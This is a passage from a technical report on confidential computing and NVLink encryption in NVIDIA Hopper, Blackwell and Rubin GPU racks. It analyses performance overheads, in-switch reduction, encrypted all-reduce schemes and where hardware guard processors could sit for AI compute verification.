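| 8 × H200 (Verma and Drean) | no | 94% | 9–13 microseconds |
| 8 × B300 (Verma and Drean) | yes | 89% | 10–15 microseconds |
| 4 × B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | yes | 88–89% with copy engines, 82% with compute cores | about 11 microseconds |

Copy engines are circuits in the GPU that only move data. Programs can also move data with the GPU's compute cores, and in Asad and Grunseid's test those transfers lost more bandwidth than copy-engine transfers did.

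Most of the delay probably does not come from encryption, since Hopper has nearly the same delay with plaintext NVLink. Verma and Drean attribute it to setup work that the GPU's firmware does for each exchange in confidential mode, although they could not inspect the firmware. Asad and Grunseid, who had no Hopper GPUs for comparison, attribute the whole delay to NVLink encryption, which Verma and Drean's results make unlikely.

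Blackwell loses about five percentage points more bandwidth than Hopper, and encryption may explain the difference. If encryption added a 16-byte authentication tag to every 256-byte packet, the tags would take up about 6% of the bandwidth. But NVIDIA has not published the format of its encrypted packets, and the two generations differ in other ways, so the match may be a coincidence.

The added delay matters most when a model generates text, because the GPUs then exchange small messages very often. A tensor-parallel model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer performs 160 all-reduces per token. At 10 to 15 microseconds each, they would add 1.6 to 2.4 milliseconds per token.

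An application's overall slowdown depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on *MiniMax-M2.7*, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. In a well-tuned setup, it was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, where fewer GPUs took part in each encrypted exchange.

They also varied the length of the prompt. When tensor parallelism split the model's attention layers across two GPUs, the loss rose from 9% at 4,000 tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. In a different model without this split, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as prompts got longer. Longer prompts increase encrypted traffic in the first case, but in the second they mainly increase the work each GPU does on its own.

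Training loses more performance. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 10 to 13% on eight B200 GPUs and attribute it entirely to encrypted communication. Verma and Drean measured a loss of 21% when they trained all the parameters of *Llama 3.3 70B* on eight B300 GPUs, and 30% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. On Hopper, with plaintext NVLink and a different model, they measured losses of 18% and 32%, so encrypted NVLink is probably not the main cause in their tests. Verma and Drean point to general overheads of confidential mode, such as the extra time the CPU needs to start each piece of work on a GPU.

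For governance, the training slowdown matters more than the 1.5 to 3% loss when running a model, because a developer that loses 10 to 30% of its training speed has a strong reason to turn confidential computing off, whatever it thinks of inspection.

### Whether Blackwell's switches can read the data

These measurements do not show where decryption happens. Decrypting and re-encrypting each packet at a switch would probably add well under a microsecond, which is too little to notice beside a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds. Authentication tags would use about the same bandwidth in hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption.

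NVIDIA's statements about Blackwell leave the question open too. The white paper mentions only an encrypted "pathway". The forum reply about cryptography hardware does not specify whether that hardware is in the GPUs, the switches or both, and hop-by-hop encryption would need it in both.

Verma and Drean state more explicitly that on Blackwell the NVLink switch is "outside the trust boundary" and so cannot work on plaintext, whereas on Hopper it is inside. Their description of Blackwell amounts to end-to-end encryption. Their company runs these systems commercially, so they may well be right, but they cite no NVIDIA document for this and could not have learned it from their benchmarks.

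The way operators manage Blackwell servers also suggests end-to-end encryption. On Hopper, the switches belong to the customer's confidential virtual machine. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the operator's software configures the switches, and several customers can share them. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines at once, each with its own two GPUs. If the switches decrypted traffic, both customers' plaintext would pass through chips that the operator configures. The customers could verify their CPU and GPUs, but not the switches' routing tables or the software that set them.

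That would be a strange design for a product meant to keep the operator out, unless the switches never see plaintext. But this is only an inference, because NVIDIA could have locked the switch firmware so that an operator can set routes but not read data, much as it lets operators manage GPUs without seeing their memory.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* does not settle whether NVIDIA's NVLink encryption is hop-by-hop or end-to-end. An appendix calls for a separate key for each pair of GPUs, which a switch would not need, but that discussion is conceptual. The paper's experiments used single H100 GPUs, and it mentions Blackwell's NVLink encryption only as an expected feature.

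The same paper explains why other technical sources are hard to use. NVIDIA's patents are abstract and cover many possible implementations, so even a patent describing end-to-end encryption would not prove that Blackwell uses it. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver, but most of the software behind confidential computing is in closed firmware or comes only as compiled programs.

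End-to-end encryption is the likelier design, but an inspector who needs to be sure should ask NVIDIA for written confirmation or test the switches.

### A test for plaintext in the switch

In-switch reduction makes it possible to test whether a switch has access to plaintext. A switch needs the unencrypted numbers to add up data from several GPUs, because adding two AES-GCM ciphertexts does not give an encryption of the sum. If ordinary in-switch reduction works on confidential traffic, the switch must have access to that traffic in plaintext.

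A correct sum is not enough to pass the test, because NVIDIA's communication software can fall back on having the GPUs do the adding. Timing can show which chips did the work. Suppose that *n* GPUs each put *S* bytes into an all-reduce. If the switches do not add, each GPU has to receive, on average, at least this many bytes:

*2(n − 1)/n · S*

Half of this is data the GPU needs to compute its own share of the sum, and half is the finished shares from the other GPUs. For eight GPUs, the total is 1.75 *S*. If the switches do the adding, each GPU receives only slightly more than *S*.

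With 9 GB per GPU and links that carry 900 GB/s each way, an all-reduce without in-switch reduction takes at least 17.5 milliseconds. In-switch reduction can cut this to about 11 milliseconds. A correct result in clearly less than 17.5 milliseconds would show that the switches did the adding. The tester should use random numbers so that data compression cannot produce the same speed-up.

If in-switch reduction does not work, the test proves much less. Verma and Drean report that confidential mode disables both in-switch reduction and multicast on Blackwell, which they attribute to the switch being outside the trust boundary. But NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential computing (2025) lists the functions that set up multicast as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too. The switches handle plaintext in that mode, so the reason must be something other than encryption, perhaps missing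 software support, and the same reason could apply to Blackwell.

### Blackwell's NVL72 racks

NVIDIA's descriptions of encrypted NVLink on Blackwell cover at most eight GPUs. The white paper gives a limit of eight GPUs per confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's later product article names the HGX B200 and HGX B300 servers but not the GB200 NVL72 rack.

The CPUs in Blackwell's NVL72 racks also don't match the documented setup. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell requires an Intel or AMD CPU with specific security features, but these racks use NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs.

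VentureBeat describes the next-generation Rubin rack as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across its CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. If that is correct, the GB200 and GB300 racks do not have confidential computing across all three.

A 72-GPU rack can offer confidential computing on individual GPUs without encrypting the NVLink traffic among them. Supermicro's *Secure AI* could give the impression that the GB300 NVL72 encrypts this traffic, because it promotes confidential computing for both that rack and the HGX B300.

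Until NVIDIA documents otherwise, an inspector should assume that these racks carry NVLink data in plaintext and that each of the 18 switch chips can read the data passing through it. A physical tap may also be easier to install than on a Hopper server. The forum reply about Hopper assumed that an attacker would have to alter a circuit board. In an NVL72 rack, the links pass through connectors to the backplane, and an attacker might be able to insert a device there without altering a board.

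NVIDIA may be able to add encryption to these racks later. It used new software to enable NVLink encryption on eight-GPU B200 servers that customers already had. The NVL72 racks use GPUs of the same generation, which may contain the same encryption circuits. The switches might not need new hardware if they only have to forward ciphertext. But the CPU requirement would remain, and it could be the harder problem.

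### Rubin's rack-scale claim

NVIDIA calls Rubin the third generation of its confidential computing. According to NVIDIA, the Vera Rubin NVL72 forms "a unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the interconnects. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus and the entire NVLink fabric. One protected group now contains nine times as many GPUs as it did in the Blackwell servers.

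These descriptions, like "every link is encrypted", could apply to either hop-by-hop or end-to-end encryption. NVIDIA does not specify on its product page whether the switch chips are trusted components of the "unified security domain" or only carry its data.

On its product page, NVIDIA promises that Rubin will perform close to unencrypted systems at rack scale, and gives a figure of up to 98% for confidential computing in general. The benchmark it published to support that figure ran on an eight-GPU HGX B300, a Blackwell server, so it shows little about traffic among 72 Rubin GPUs. The model tested lost between 1% and 7.5% of its throughput, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts, so 98% is near the favourable end of the range.

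The product page also describes Confidential Bare-Metal, a version of confidential computing without virtual machines. AI labs and other model owners operate and verify dedicated machines themselves, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. This suits a lab that does not trust the company hosting its hardware. In a governed rack, it would give the party under inspection more control over the machine.

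The timing test would also work on Rubin. With 72 GPUs, each GPU would have to receive at least 1.97 *S* bytes if the switches did not add, so the difference would be even easier to see than with eight. If the test showed in-switch reduction on confidential data, Rubin's switches would belong inside the trust boundary for that data.

Even then, the switches could read everything only if ordinary reads and writes used the same keys as the data for reduction. The same condition applies to UALink 2.0.

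## Computation inside the switch and its need for plaintext

A switch can forward data that it cannot read, but NVIDIA's switches normally need plaintext to do the additions in an all-reduce. Programs use all-reduce heavily. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023), a design for encrypted all-reduce, cites studies of supercomputers in which all-reduce and a closely related operation took 30 to 40% of the time programs spent on group communication.

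### All-reduce on four GPUs

Suppose four GPUs hold four numbers each, and every GPU needs the total of each column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| GPU 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPU 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| GPU 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends only to the next one, and GPU 4 sends to GPU 1. For column 1, GPU 1 sends its 1 to GPU 2, which adds 5 and sends 6 to GPU 3. GPU 3 adds 2 and sends 8 to GPU 4, which adds 3 to get the total, 11. The GPUs sum the other columns at the same time, starting each column at a different GPU. After three steps, each GPU holds one finished total. The GPUs then pass the totals around the ring in three more steps, until every GPU has all four. By the end, each GPU has sent six numbers and received six.

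The ring exists only in software, and in an NVL72 rack each of these transfers still crosses a switch chip. The switch only forwards the data and the GPUs do the adding, so each transfer can use ordinary end-to-end encryption between the two GPUs involved.

With in-switch reduction, GPU 1 requests the total of column 1 from the switch. The switch reads 1, 5, 2 and 3 from the four GPUs, adds them and returns 11. GPU 1 then sends the 11 back to the switch once, and the switch copies it to all four GPUs. The other GPUs do the same for their columns. Each GPU sends five numbers, which are its four original numbers and one total. It also receives five, which are the total it requested and a copy of all four totals.

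For *n* GPUs with *S* bytes each, a ring moves *2(n − 1)/n · S* bytes in each direction per GPU, and in-switch reduction moves *(n + 1)/n · S*. The saving is small for four GPUs but approaches a factor of two in large groups.

| GPUs in the group | Ring, each way | In-switch reduction, each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 *S* | 1.25 *S* | 1.2 |
| 8 | 1.75 *S* | 1.125 *S* | 1.56 |
| 72 | 1.97 *S* | 1.01 *S* | 1.95 |

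Small messages benefit instead from needing fewer sequential steps. A ring of 72 GPUs needs 142 of these steps, while in-switch reduction needs two exchanges with the switch. Communication software can also save steps by arranging the GPUs in a tree, so the practical difference is smaller. Earlier work that Chrapek and colleagues cite found that computing in the network cut the delay by a factor of 3 to 18.

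Verma and Drean point out that in-switch reduction also frees the GPU's compute cores from adding data together, so the cores can work on the model while the data moves. It does little for expert parallelism, in which GPUs send one another different data and there is nothing to add.

### Copying ciphertext is possible, adding it is not

All-reduce in the switch combines reduction, which adds data, with multicast, which copies it. Descriptions often don't distinguish the two. Verma and Drean call both "multicast", and the naming in NVIDIA's software makes this easy to do. Version 2.28 of NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, offers one mode for GPUs that read and write each other's memory directly and another, "Multimem", that uses the hardware multicast feature. The instructions behind Multimem cover adding as well as copying, so a program that loses access to this mode can no longer do either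 in the switch.

Encryption affects the two functions differently. A switch can copy ciphertext as easily as plaintext. If GPUs 1 to 4 share a key, GPU 1 can encrypt the number 11 once, the switch can copy the ciphertext to the other three, and each can decrypt it. The readable header would have to identify the group instead of a single receiver, because the switch cannot rewrite an authenticated header for each copy. The GPUs would also need separate ranges of nonces so that no two used the same nonce. Sharing a key would also let any GPU in the group forge a message from any other.

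Encrypted multicast would reduce how much data each GPU sends, but not how much it receives. In the four-GPU example, each GPU would send three numbers to the GPUs responsible for those columns and then send its finished total once, so it would send four numbers instead of six. It would still receive six numbers, three to add up and three finished totals. Because NVLink carries data both ways at once, a large all-reduce would take as long as before.

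The larger saving comes from reduction, which ordinary encryption rules out. If the numbers 5 and 3, in binary 0101 and 0011, are encrypted by XOR with the keystreams 0110 and 1010, the ciphertexts are 0011 and 1001. A switch would add these as 3 and 9 to get 12, or 1100. A GPU that removed both keystreams from this sum would get 0000 instead of 8. Addition, unlike XOR, carries from one binary digit to the next, so the keystreams no longer cancel. Authentication would also fail, because each tag matches only one sender's ciphertext, not the sum.

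The loss of reduction on Blackwell is therefore consistent with a switch that has no keys. Multicast is also lost, either by design choice or because NVIDIA's software offers the two as a package.

### What Blackwell loses in confidential mode

Multicast and in-switch reduction are disabled in Blackwell's confidential mode, so all-reduce falls back to rings or trees of encrypted transfers between GPUs. Verma and Drean compared confidential mode with normal operation by running the large language model Kimi K2.6 on B300 GPUs with vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

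| Simultaneous requests | Throughput kept on 4 GPUs | Throughput kept on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 4 | 64% | 43% |
| 128 (saturated) | 73% | 68% |

Verma and Drean attribute the wider loss on eight GPUs partly to the missing multicast. The table is weak evidence for that, because confidential mode also adds fixed delays unrelated to the switch, and these take up a larger share of the time when eight GPUs finish their own work sooner. With one request, four GPUs keep 59% of their throughput, so the extra delay is about 0.7 times their normal time per token. If eight GPUs are normally 1.7 times as fast as four and have the same delay added to each token, they would keep 46% of their throughput, which is what Verma and Drean measured.

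The result for four requests is harder to explain this way. Even if eight GPUs were twice as fast as four, a constant delay would leave them with 47%, and the measured figure was 43%. Slower all-reduce may account for the difference. But most of these figures come from a single run, and another table in the same article lists 52% for decoding on eight GPUs at both one and four requests, so the four-point gap means little.

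A comparison with Hopper does not isolate the effect either. Verma and Drean list the loss of multicast as one of two main reasons why Blackwell slows down more than Hopper in confidential mode. But Hopper's Protected PCIe mode apparently lacks multicast too, and if so, the loss of multicast cannot explain the difference. Their other reason, the extra time a CPU takes to start work on a GPU, has better support. Confidential mode raised that time from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on a B300, about 3.5 times as long, compared with about twice as long on Hopper. The overhead on Blackwell doubled when a second GPU was added, and Verma and Drean could not explain why.

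Verma and Drean's comparisons turn the whole confidential system on or off, including the encryption of the CPU's memory. A cleaner experiment would leave confidential mode off and disable only in-switch reduction.

For large messages, the transfer time can be estimated from the amount of data. In the Llama training example from Raffi and colleagues, each GPU all-reduces about 10.8 GB per training step in groups of four. Each GPU would send and receive 16.2 GB each way with a ring and 13.5 GB with in-switch reduction. At 900 GB/s, the ring would take 18 milliseconds and in-switch reduction 15. All-reducing the same 10.8 GB per GPU across 72 GPUs would take about 24 milliseconds with a ring and 12 with in-switch reduction.

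### The reported 61% slowdown

A far larger figure circulated in May 2026. According to *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news, confidential mode on Blackwell reduced the performance of *Qwen3.5 397B*, a mixture-of-experts model running on the serving program SGLang, by 61%. Verda, a European cloud company, first reported the figure in a GitHub issue, and the research firm SemiAnalysis then publicised it. The article does not give the number of GPUs or simultaneous requests, both of which made a large difference in Verma and Drean's results.

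Most of the slowdown could probably be fixed in software, although the article describes it as a permanent consequence of the hardware. The missing hardware function may be permanent, but its loss also disabled optimisations that did not depend on it. SGLang normally uses a fused kernel, a single GPU program that combines an all-reduce with neighbouring calculations. This kernel required memory set up for multicast. Without that memory, SGLang fell back to slower, separate operations. Verma and Drean describe how NVIDIA changed the requirement to ordinary shared GPU memory, which allowed the fused kernel to run in confidential mode.

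NVIDIA claims up to 98% of normal performance. The benchmark behind this claim used the same model with that patch and a second one, to FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, and the loss was only 1 to 7.5%. Verda now advertises confidential computing on several B300 or B200 GPUs at up to 99% of full speed.

NVIDIA changed several things at once, so the improvement from 61% to single figures does not measure how much losing multicast slows the system. One fix had a separate worker copy each new token back to the CPU, so that the main program no longer had to wait. Another corrected the timer that the software uses to choose the fastest version of a routine. Yin and Wang show that such details can cause almost all of the slowdown. In one vLLM test, 1,138 slow, small copies took up 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost to confidential mode, so the switches could account for at most 0.02 seconds.

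NVIDIA's comparison may also understate the loss. It ran without SGLang's option for symmetric memory, an arrangement of matching buffers on every GPU that NCCL's new Multimem mode requires. The normal system may therefore not have made full use of the switches, which would make the measured loss from confidential mode smaller. NVIDIA also does not report how many GPUs shared the model. At one byte per parameter, the model needs at least two B300 GPUs, and a test on two would reveal little about groups of eight or more.

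Still, these results make it hard to attribute a large slowdown to the switch alone. Verma and Drean measured as little as about 1% extra delay between tokens on Blackwell, using software adapted to confidential mode and no computation in the switches.

### Letting the switch decrypt

Designers can restore in-switch reduction by giving the switch the encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne propose this for SHARP, NVIDIA's technology for adding up data in network switches. NVLink SHARP is the NVLink version. The switch would become a trusted guard node that decrypts the data, does the computation and encrypts the result. UALink 2.0 takes a similar approach for commercial customers.

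This keeps the full speed of in-switch reduction, including for floating-point numbers, and lets every link carry authenticated ciphertext. But each switch chip then needs the same physical protection, attestation and auditing as a guard on an accelerator, because a compromised chip could read or change the data it adds up.

Chrapek and colleagues object that every switch in an ordinary data-centre network would need keys, because nobody knows in advance which switches a message will cross. This objection is much weaker inside an NVL72 rack, where the wiring is fixed, every GPU connects to every switch chip, and the group of chips that need keys is small and known. The researchers' other concern is that decryption at the switch adds delay, but NVLink's encryption circuits already run close to full speed in the GPUs, and similar circuits could go into the switch.

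Getting such a switch built and audited would take longer. The switch chip itself has to do the addition, at terabytes per second, so a guard attached later could not do it and NVIDIA would have to change the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding guard hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A new switch would probably face similar delays. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting the guard in a separate block inside a proprietary chip, so that the guard's design can be published for outside audit. In a switch, that block could decrypt, add and re-encrypt the data, while the routing circuits outside it handled only ciphertext.

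### Encryption that allows addition

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. General-purpose versions are far too slow for computation inside the switch and can make messages thousands of times larger. Chrapek and colleagues designed HEAR for all-reduce alone. Each participant adds a secret random-looking number, called noise, to its data. The switch adds up the noisy values, and the receivers subtract the total noise.

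Column 1 of the earlier example can show this with 4-bit numbers. The arithmetic is modulo 16, so counting returns to 0 after 15.

| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 | Sum modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Noise | 9 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Ciphertext | 10 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 3 |

The switch receives only the ciphertexts and adds them to get 3. Each GPU subtracts the total noise, 8, to get −5, which is 11 modulo 16.

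In this simple version, every GPU has to work out the noise of every other GPU to find the total. HEAR avoids this by making most of the noise cancel. Participant *i* adds its own noise *rᵢ* and subtracts its neighbour's:

*cᵢ = xᵢ + rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁*

The last participant adds only its own noise. When the switch adds the ciphertexts, all the noise cancels except *r₁*, so a receiver has to compute only one noise value, however large the group. The participants generate the noise with AES from shared keys and change it for every all-reduce. For integers, the ciphertext is no larger than the data, the result is exact and the switch needs no new hardware. The encryption meets a standard test of secrecy, under which an attacker learns nothing useful even by choosing data to be encrypted.

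Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on a Swiss supercomputer with up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines. It consistently reached about 80% of the throughput of unencrypted all-reduce, and 85% at its peak. For a 16-byte message between two processes, HEAR added 7.1% to the communication time. In simulated training of four neural networks, each iteration took 3 to 31% longer. The slowdown was largest for ResNet-152, an image-recognition network whose communication consisted entirely of all-reduces.

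These tests ran on CPUs with a 100-gigabit network, so they are little evidence of speed on NVLink. One CPU core encrypted at most 9 GB/s, and a Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s, so matching that rate would take 100 such cores. A version for NVLink would need dedicated circuits in the GPU.

HEAR is also much weaker for floating-point numbers, which most AI training uses. It multiplies each number by noise rather than adding it, and all participants must use the same noise to keep their numbers on the same scale. Two GPUs that contribute the same number therefore send the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell that the numbers match. The scheme is designed to resist an attacker who only observes ciphertexts or can submit data through one participant, but not one who can submit data through all of them.

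The switch would need new adders as well, because the encrypted numbers need two more bits for the exponent, the part that sets a number's scale. Designers can take these bits from the number's digits, which reduces precision by up to a factor of ten, or make the message longer. BF16, a common 16-bit format in AI, has only seven bits for the digits, so losing two would significantly reduce its precision. Adding two bits to each number instead would make messages 12.5% larger. Designers could also convert the data to fixed-point numbers, which HEAR handles as safely as integers, but the GPUs would then have to agree on a scale before each exchange and leave enough room for the total.

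For a governed rack, the lack of authentication is a worse problem than the loss of precision. If a switch adds 5 to the encrypted sum, the decrypted sum also increases by 5, and the GPUs cannot detect the change. Chrapek and colleagues describe tags that a switch can add up along with the data, so that the receivers can check the total. But with reasonable security, these tags could more than triple the size of a message. In-switch reduction at most halves the traffic compared with a ring, so a ring with ordinary AES-GCM would move less data than in-switch reduction with these tags, and would protect it better. Chrapek and colleagues know of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

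HEAR cannot find the largest or smallest of several numbers either. If the switch could compare ciphertexts, an attacker could submit larger and larger values until one exceeded the secret number. The lack of these operations limits HEAR's use for AI, but less than the problems with floating-point numbers and authentication do.

### Leaving the computation to the GPUs

Keeping computation out of the switch requires no new cryptography and no trusted switch, and Blackwell already works this way. To recover part of the lost speed, Verma and Drean recommend running two copies of a model on four GPUs each instead of one copy on eight, because each exchange then involves fewer GPUs. They also recommend rewriting GPU programs that use multicast for only a small part of their work. Mixture-of-experts models lose less speed where their traffic consists of tokens sent to different experts.

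Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would tolerate guard hardware that raises costs by 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from leaders. The 1 to 7.5% throughput loss that NVIDIA measured would require about 1 to 8% more hardware for the same output. Running models without in-switch computation could therefore be acceptable under regulation, at least with well-adapted software. This is less certain for training. The 21% loss that Verma and Drean measured on eight B300 GPUs would require 27% more hardware, but they did not determine how much of this loss, if any, came from the switches.

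### Why designers may trust the switch again

Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to fix the slow start of GPU work, but call the loss of multicast "more structural". The incentive to restore in-switch computation will probably grow with the number of GPUs in a confidential group. A ring moves 1.56 times as much data as in-switch reduction on eight GPUs, and almost twice as much on 72. To deliver the speed it promises for the Rubin rack in *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA could trust the switches for workloads with large all-reduces, but it has not announced that it does.

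In a governed rack, communication is slower for the owner without in-switch computation, but allowing it means the inspector must take the risk of trusting the switch. The owner therefore has a legitimate commercial reason to ask for in-switch computation, so an inspector could not treat the request as a sign of cheating.

A compromise would be to give the switches keys only for the data they add up and encrypt everything else end to end. This would help most where all-reduce makes up little of the traffic. In the Llama example, all-reduces account for about 70% of the data that GPUs put into exchanges within one copy of the model, so the switches could still read most of that data.

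## Where guard processors can sit in the rack

End-to-end encryption leaves plaintext only inside the accelerators, so a guard processor anywhere else must take over the encryption or receive keys, or it can only measure and stop traffic. The easiest place to add a guard is the network card that connects a rack to the outside, but data that stays on NVLink never passes through that card.

### The interlock

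Petrie and Aarne propose putting a guard component, which they call an interlock, on the main data path, so that data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through it. An interlock handles the data itself and can block it, whereas a guard beside the data path, such as one on the module that manages a server's power, depends on readings that an attacker may be able to fake.

The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes the design easier to adapt to new chips and requires less information from the manufacturer. But it has to keep up with the data path, and it may need an upgrade whenever that path gets faster. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lighter version that only reads a buffer the data passes through and leaves encryption to separate circuits. The guard would recheck only part of the work. They would like it to have about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing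 power, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 processing units.

An interlock could be a block of circuits on the accelerator die, a small chip next to the die, part of the accelerator's memory, or a separate device that works as a network relay or switch. Interlocks closer to the die need to be much faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its memory, 900 GB/s over NVLink and 128 GB/s over PCIe.

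An interlock fails if data can bypass it. A GPU in an NVL72 rack has NVLink connections to the switches and a separate connection to its CPU, NVLink-C2C, which can carry data from the outside network. A guard on only one of these routes leaves the other open.

### Five placements compared

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a GB200 rack and the second is for a Rubin rack. NVIDIA now lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per Rubin GPU, counting both directions. It originally announced 3.6 TB/s, and its NVLink page still gives the matching rack total of 260 TB/s. At 3.6 TB/s, the Rubin figures in the first three rows would be 20% higher.

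| Position of the guard | Guards per rack | Bandwidth per guard, each way | NVLink in plaintext | NVLink encrypted hop by hop | NVLink encrypted end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU die or package | 72 / 72 | 0.9 / 1.5 TB/s | reads and blocks | reads and blocks | reads and blocks |
| Each link between GPU and switch | 1,296 / 2,592 | 50 / 42 GB/s | reads and blocks | counts and cuts, or reads with link keys | counts and cuts, or reads with the GPUs' keys |
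| Each switch chip | 18 / 36 | 3.6 / 3 TB/s | reads and blocks | reads and blocks | counts and cuts, or reads with the GPUs' keys |
| Each network card | 72 / 144, plus front-end cards | 50 / 100 GB/s | no access | no access | no access |
| Boundary of the rack | 1 / 1 | at least 3.6 / 16.2 TB/s | no access | no access | no access |

"Counts and cuts" means the guard can measure traffic and stop it but cannot read it. In the positions listed in the last two rows, a guard has no access to NVLink traffic but can read and block data that leaves the rack, unless the owner encrypts that data first.

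### On the accelerator

A guard between a GPU's processing units and its NVLink ports can read outgoing data before encryption and incoming data after decryption, whether the encryption is hop-by-hop or end-to-end. It can hold back a transfer, reject incoming data or stop the GPU. Tampering is also hardest at this position, because an attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam to alter signals that stay within the chip.

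A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies with a 10 TB/s connection between them, according to NVIDIA. If both dies have NVLink ports, a guard block on only one of them would miss some of the traffic.

Petrie and Aarne also consider putting the guard in the GPU's memory, where it could take snapshots of a model's weights and intermediate results. Memory makers such as Samsung are developing memory with built-in processors, so this option might depend less on NVIDIA. But the guard would sit on a much faster path than NVLink. NVIDIA lists 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth for a Rubin GPU, more than six times its NVLink bandwidth.

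Existing GPUs already contain small processors that might serve as guards after a firmware update. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each GPU, and some have full access to the chip. They could hardly inspect all 900 GB/s of traffic in each direction, but they could sample it. But the auditor would have to trust proprietary firmware on a proprietary chip, which a separate open-source guard is meant to avoid.

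Adding new guard hardware to the die would require NVIDIA's help, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with this hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

### On the links between accelerator and switch

One NVLink link in a GB200 rack carries 50 GB/s each way, which the chips in today's network cards could handle. But the rack has 1,296 of these links, and each GPU spreads its data over 18 of them. A guard on one link would therefore hold only a fraction of a large transfer, and the guards would have to pool their fragments to check a result. One guard for all 18 links of a GPU would avoid this, but it would have to handle 900 GB/s each way.

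A passive tap copies the signal and cannot block anything. A guard that blocks traffic has to receive each packet and send it on, which adds delay and requires knowledge of NVLink's unpublished protocol. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps on NVLink as very difficult to add. According to the paper, taps should pose fewer problems between servers, where bandwidth is closer to 100 GB/s, specifications are more open and parts are easier to replace. However, taps further out reveal less.

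Tapping may get even harder in the planned Rubin Ultra generation. Each pair of wires will carry signals in both directions at once, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. A tap would have to separate the two overlapping signals before decoding either one.

Hop-by-hop encryption is designed for the GPU and the switch to share a key, so a relay on the link between them would have to act as a man-in-the-middle, with one encrypted link to the GPU and another to the switch. It would decrypt and re-encrypt all the data, as a switch does, and would need the same protection as the switch.

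### In the switch

Placing guards in the switches requires the fewest installations on the NVLink path, 18 in a GB200 rack. Each guard would handle traffic from all 72 GPUs. A guard inside the switch chip could block any pair of GPUs from communicating. It could also read their data if the traffic is plaintext or encrypted hop by hop, but with end-to-end encryption it would need the keys.

All 18 switch chips would need guards. A guard on one chip would sample about an eighteenth of every large transfer if GPUs spread their data evenly, but software controls how GPUs use their links, so the owner could send forbidden data through the other 17 chips.

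Guards at the switches would also have to act together. NVIDIA designed the Rubin rack to send traffic through the remaining switches when a switch tray goes offline, so a guard that shuts down its own switch only slows the rack down.

A guard elsewhere in the switch tray would be easier to add than one inside the switch chip. It could collect the detailed measurements of each link that NVIDIA's Rubin switches report through their management interface. However, it could not inspect packets, and it would rely on the switch chip to report accurate measurements.

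### At the network card

For retrofits, Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects accelerators to the data-centre network. Operators can replace it without changing the GPU, and Amazon already uses its own cards in NVL72 racks. Modern NICs contain programmable processors and encryption circuits but are simpler than CPUs. Amazon's Nitro system is a precedent because it uses network cards as a security boundary between customers.

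Petrie and Aarne estimate that this kind of guard could be in use within two to four years if integration is straightforward. But large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, which would be costly to replace.

A GB200 rack has 72 such cards, one per GPU, and a Rubin rack has 144, two per GPU. Guards must also cover the front-end cards, which connect the rack to storage and the internet. On Rubin, the front-end card is BlueField-4, which has its own 64-core CPU. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can control a compute tray independently of the software running on the GPUs and CPUs. This is similar to a guard's role, but BlueField-4 serves the data-centre operator, who may be the party under inspection.

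Placing guard processors at the NICs works well for accelerators that communicate mainly through their network cards, but not in an NVL72 rack. In the Llama training example from Raffi and colleagues, each GPU contributes 19.5 GB to exchanges per step, and at most 4.4 GB of that has to leave the rack, so NIC guards would miss at least 77%. If the whole job fits in one rack, they would handle only incoming training data and whatever the owner sends out.

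This breaks the receipts that guards are meant to attach to results. Suppose GPU 3 performs *X* operations and sends its result over NVLink to GPU 41, which performs *Y* more and sends the combined result through its network card (NIC). The NIC guard at GPU 41 has no receipt from GPU 3, so it certifies *Y* operations instead of *X + Y*. If all 72 GPUs contributed equally, the guard would report 1/72 of the true total.

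The guards can correct this by treating the rack as a single accelerator and attributing the work of all 72 GPUs to every output. Small jobs would then appear up to 72 times as large as they are, but nobody could hide computation by moving it over NVLink. This requires confirmation that these 72 GPUs have no NVLink connection to any others.

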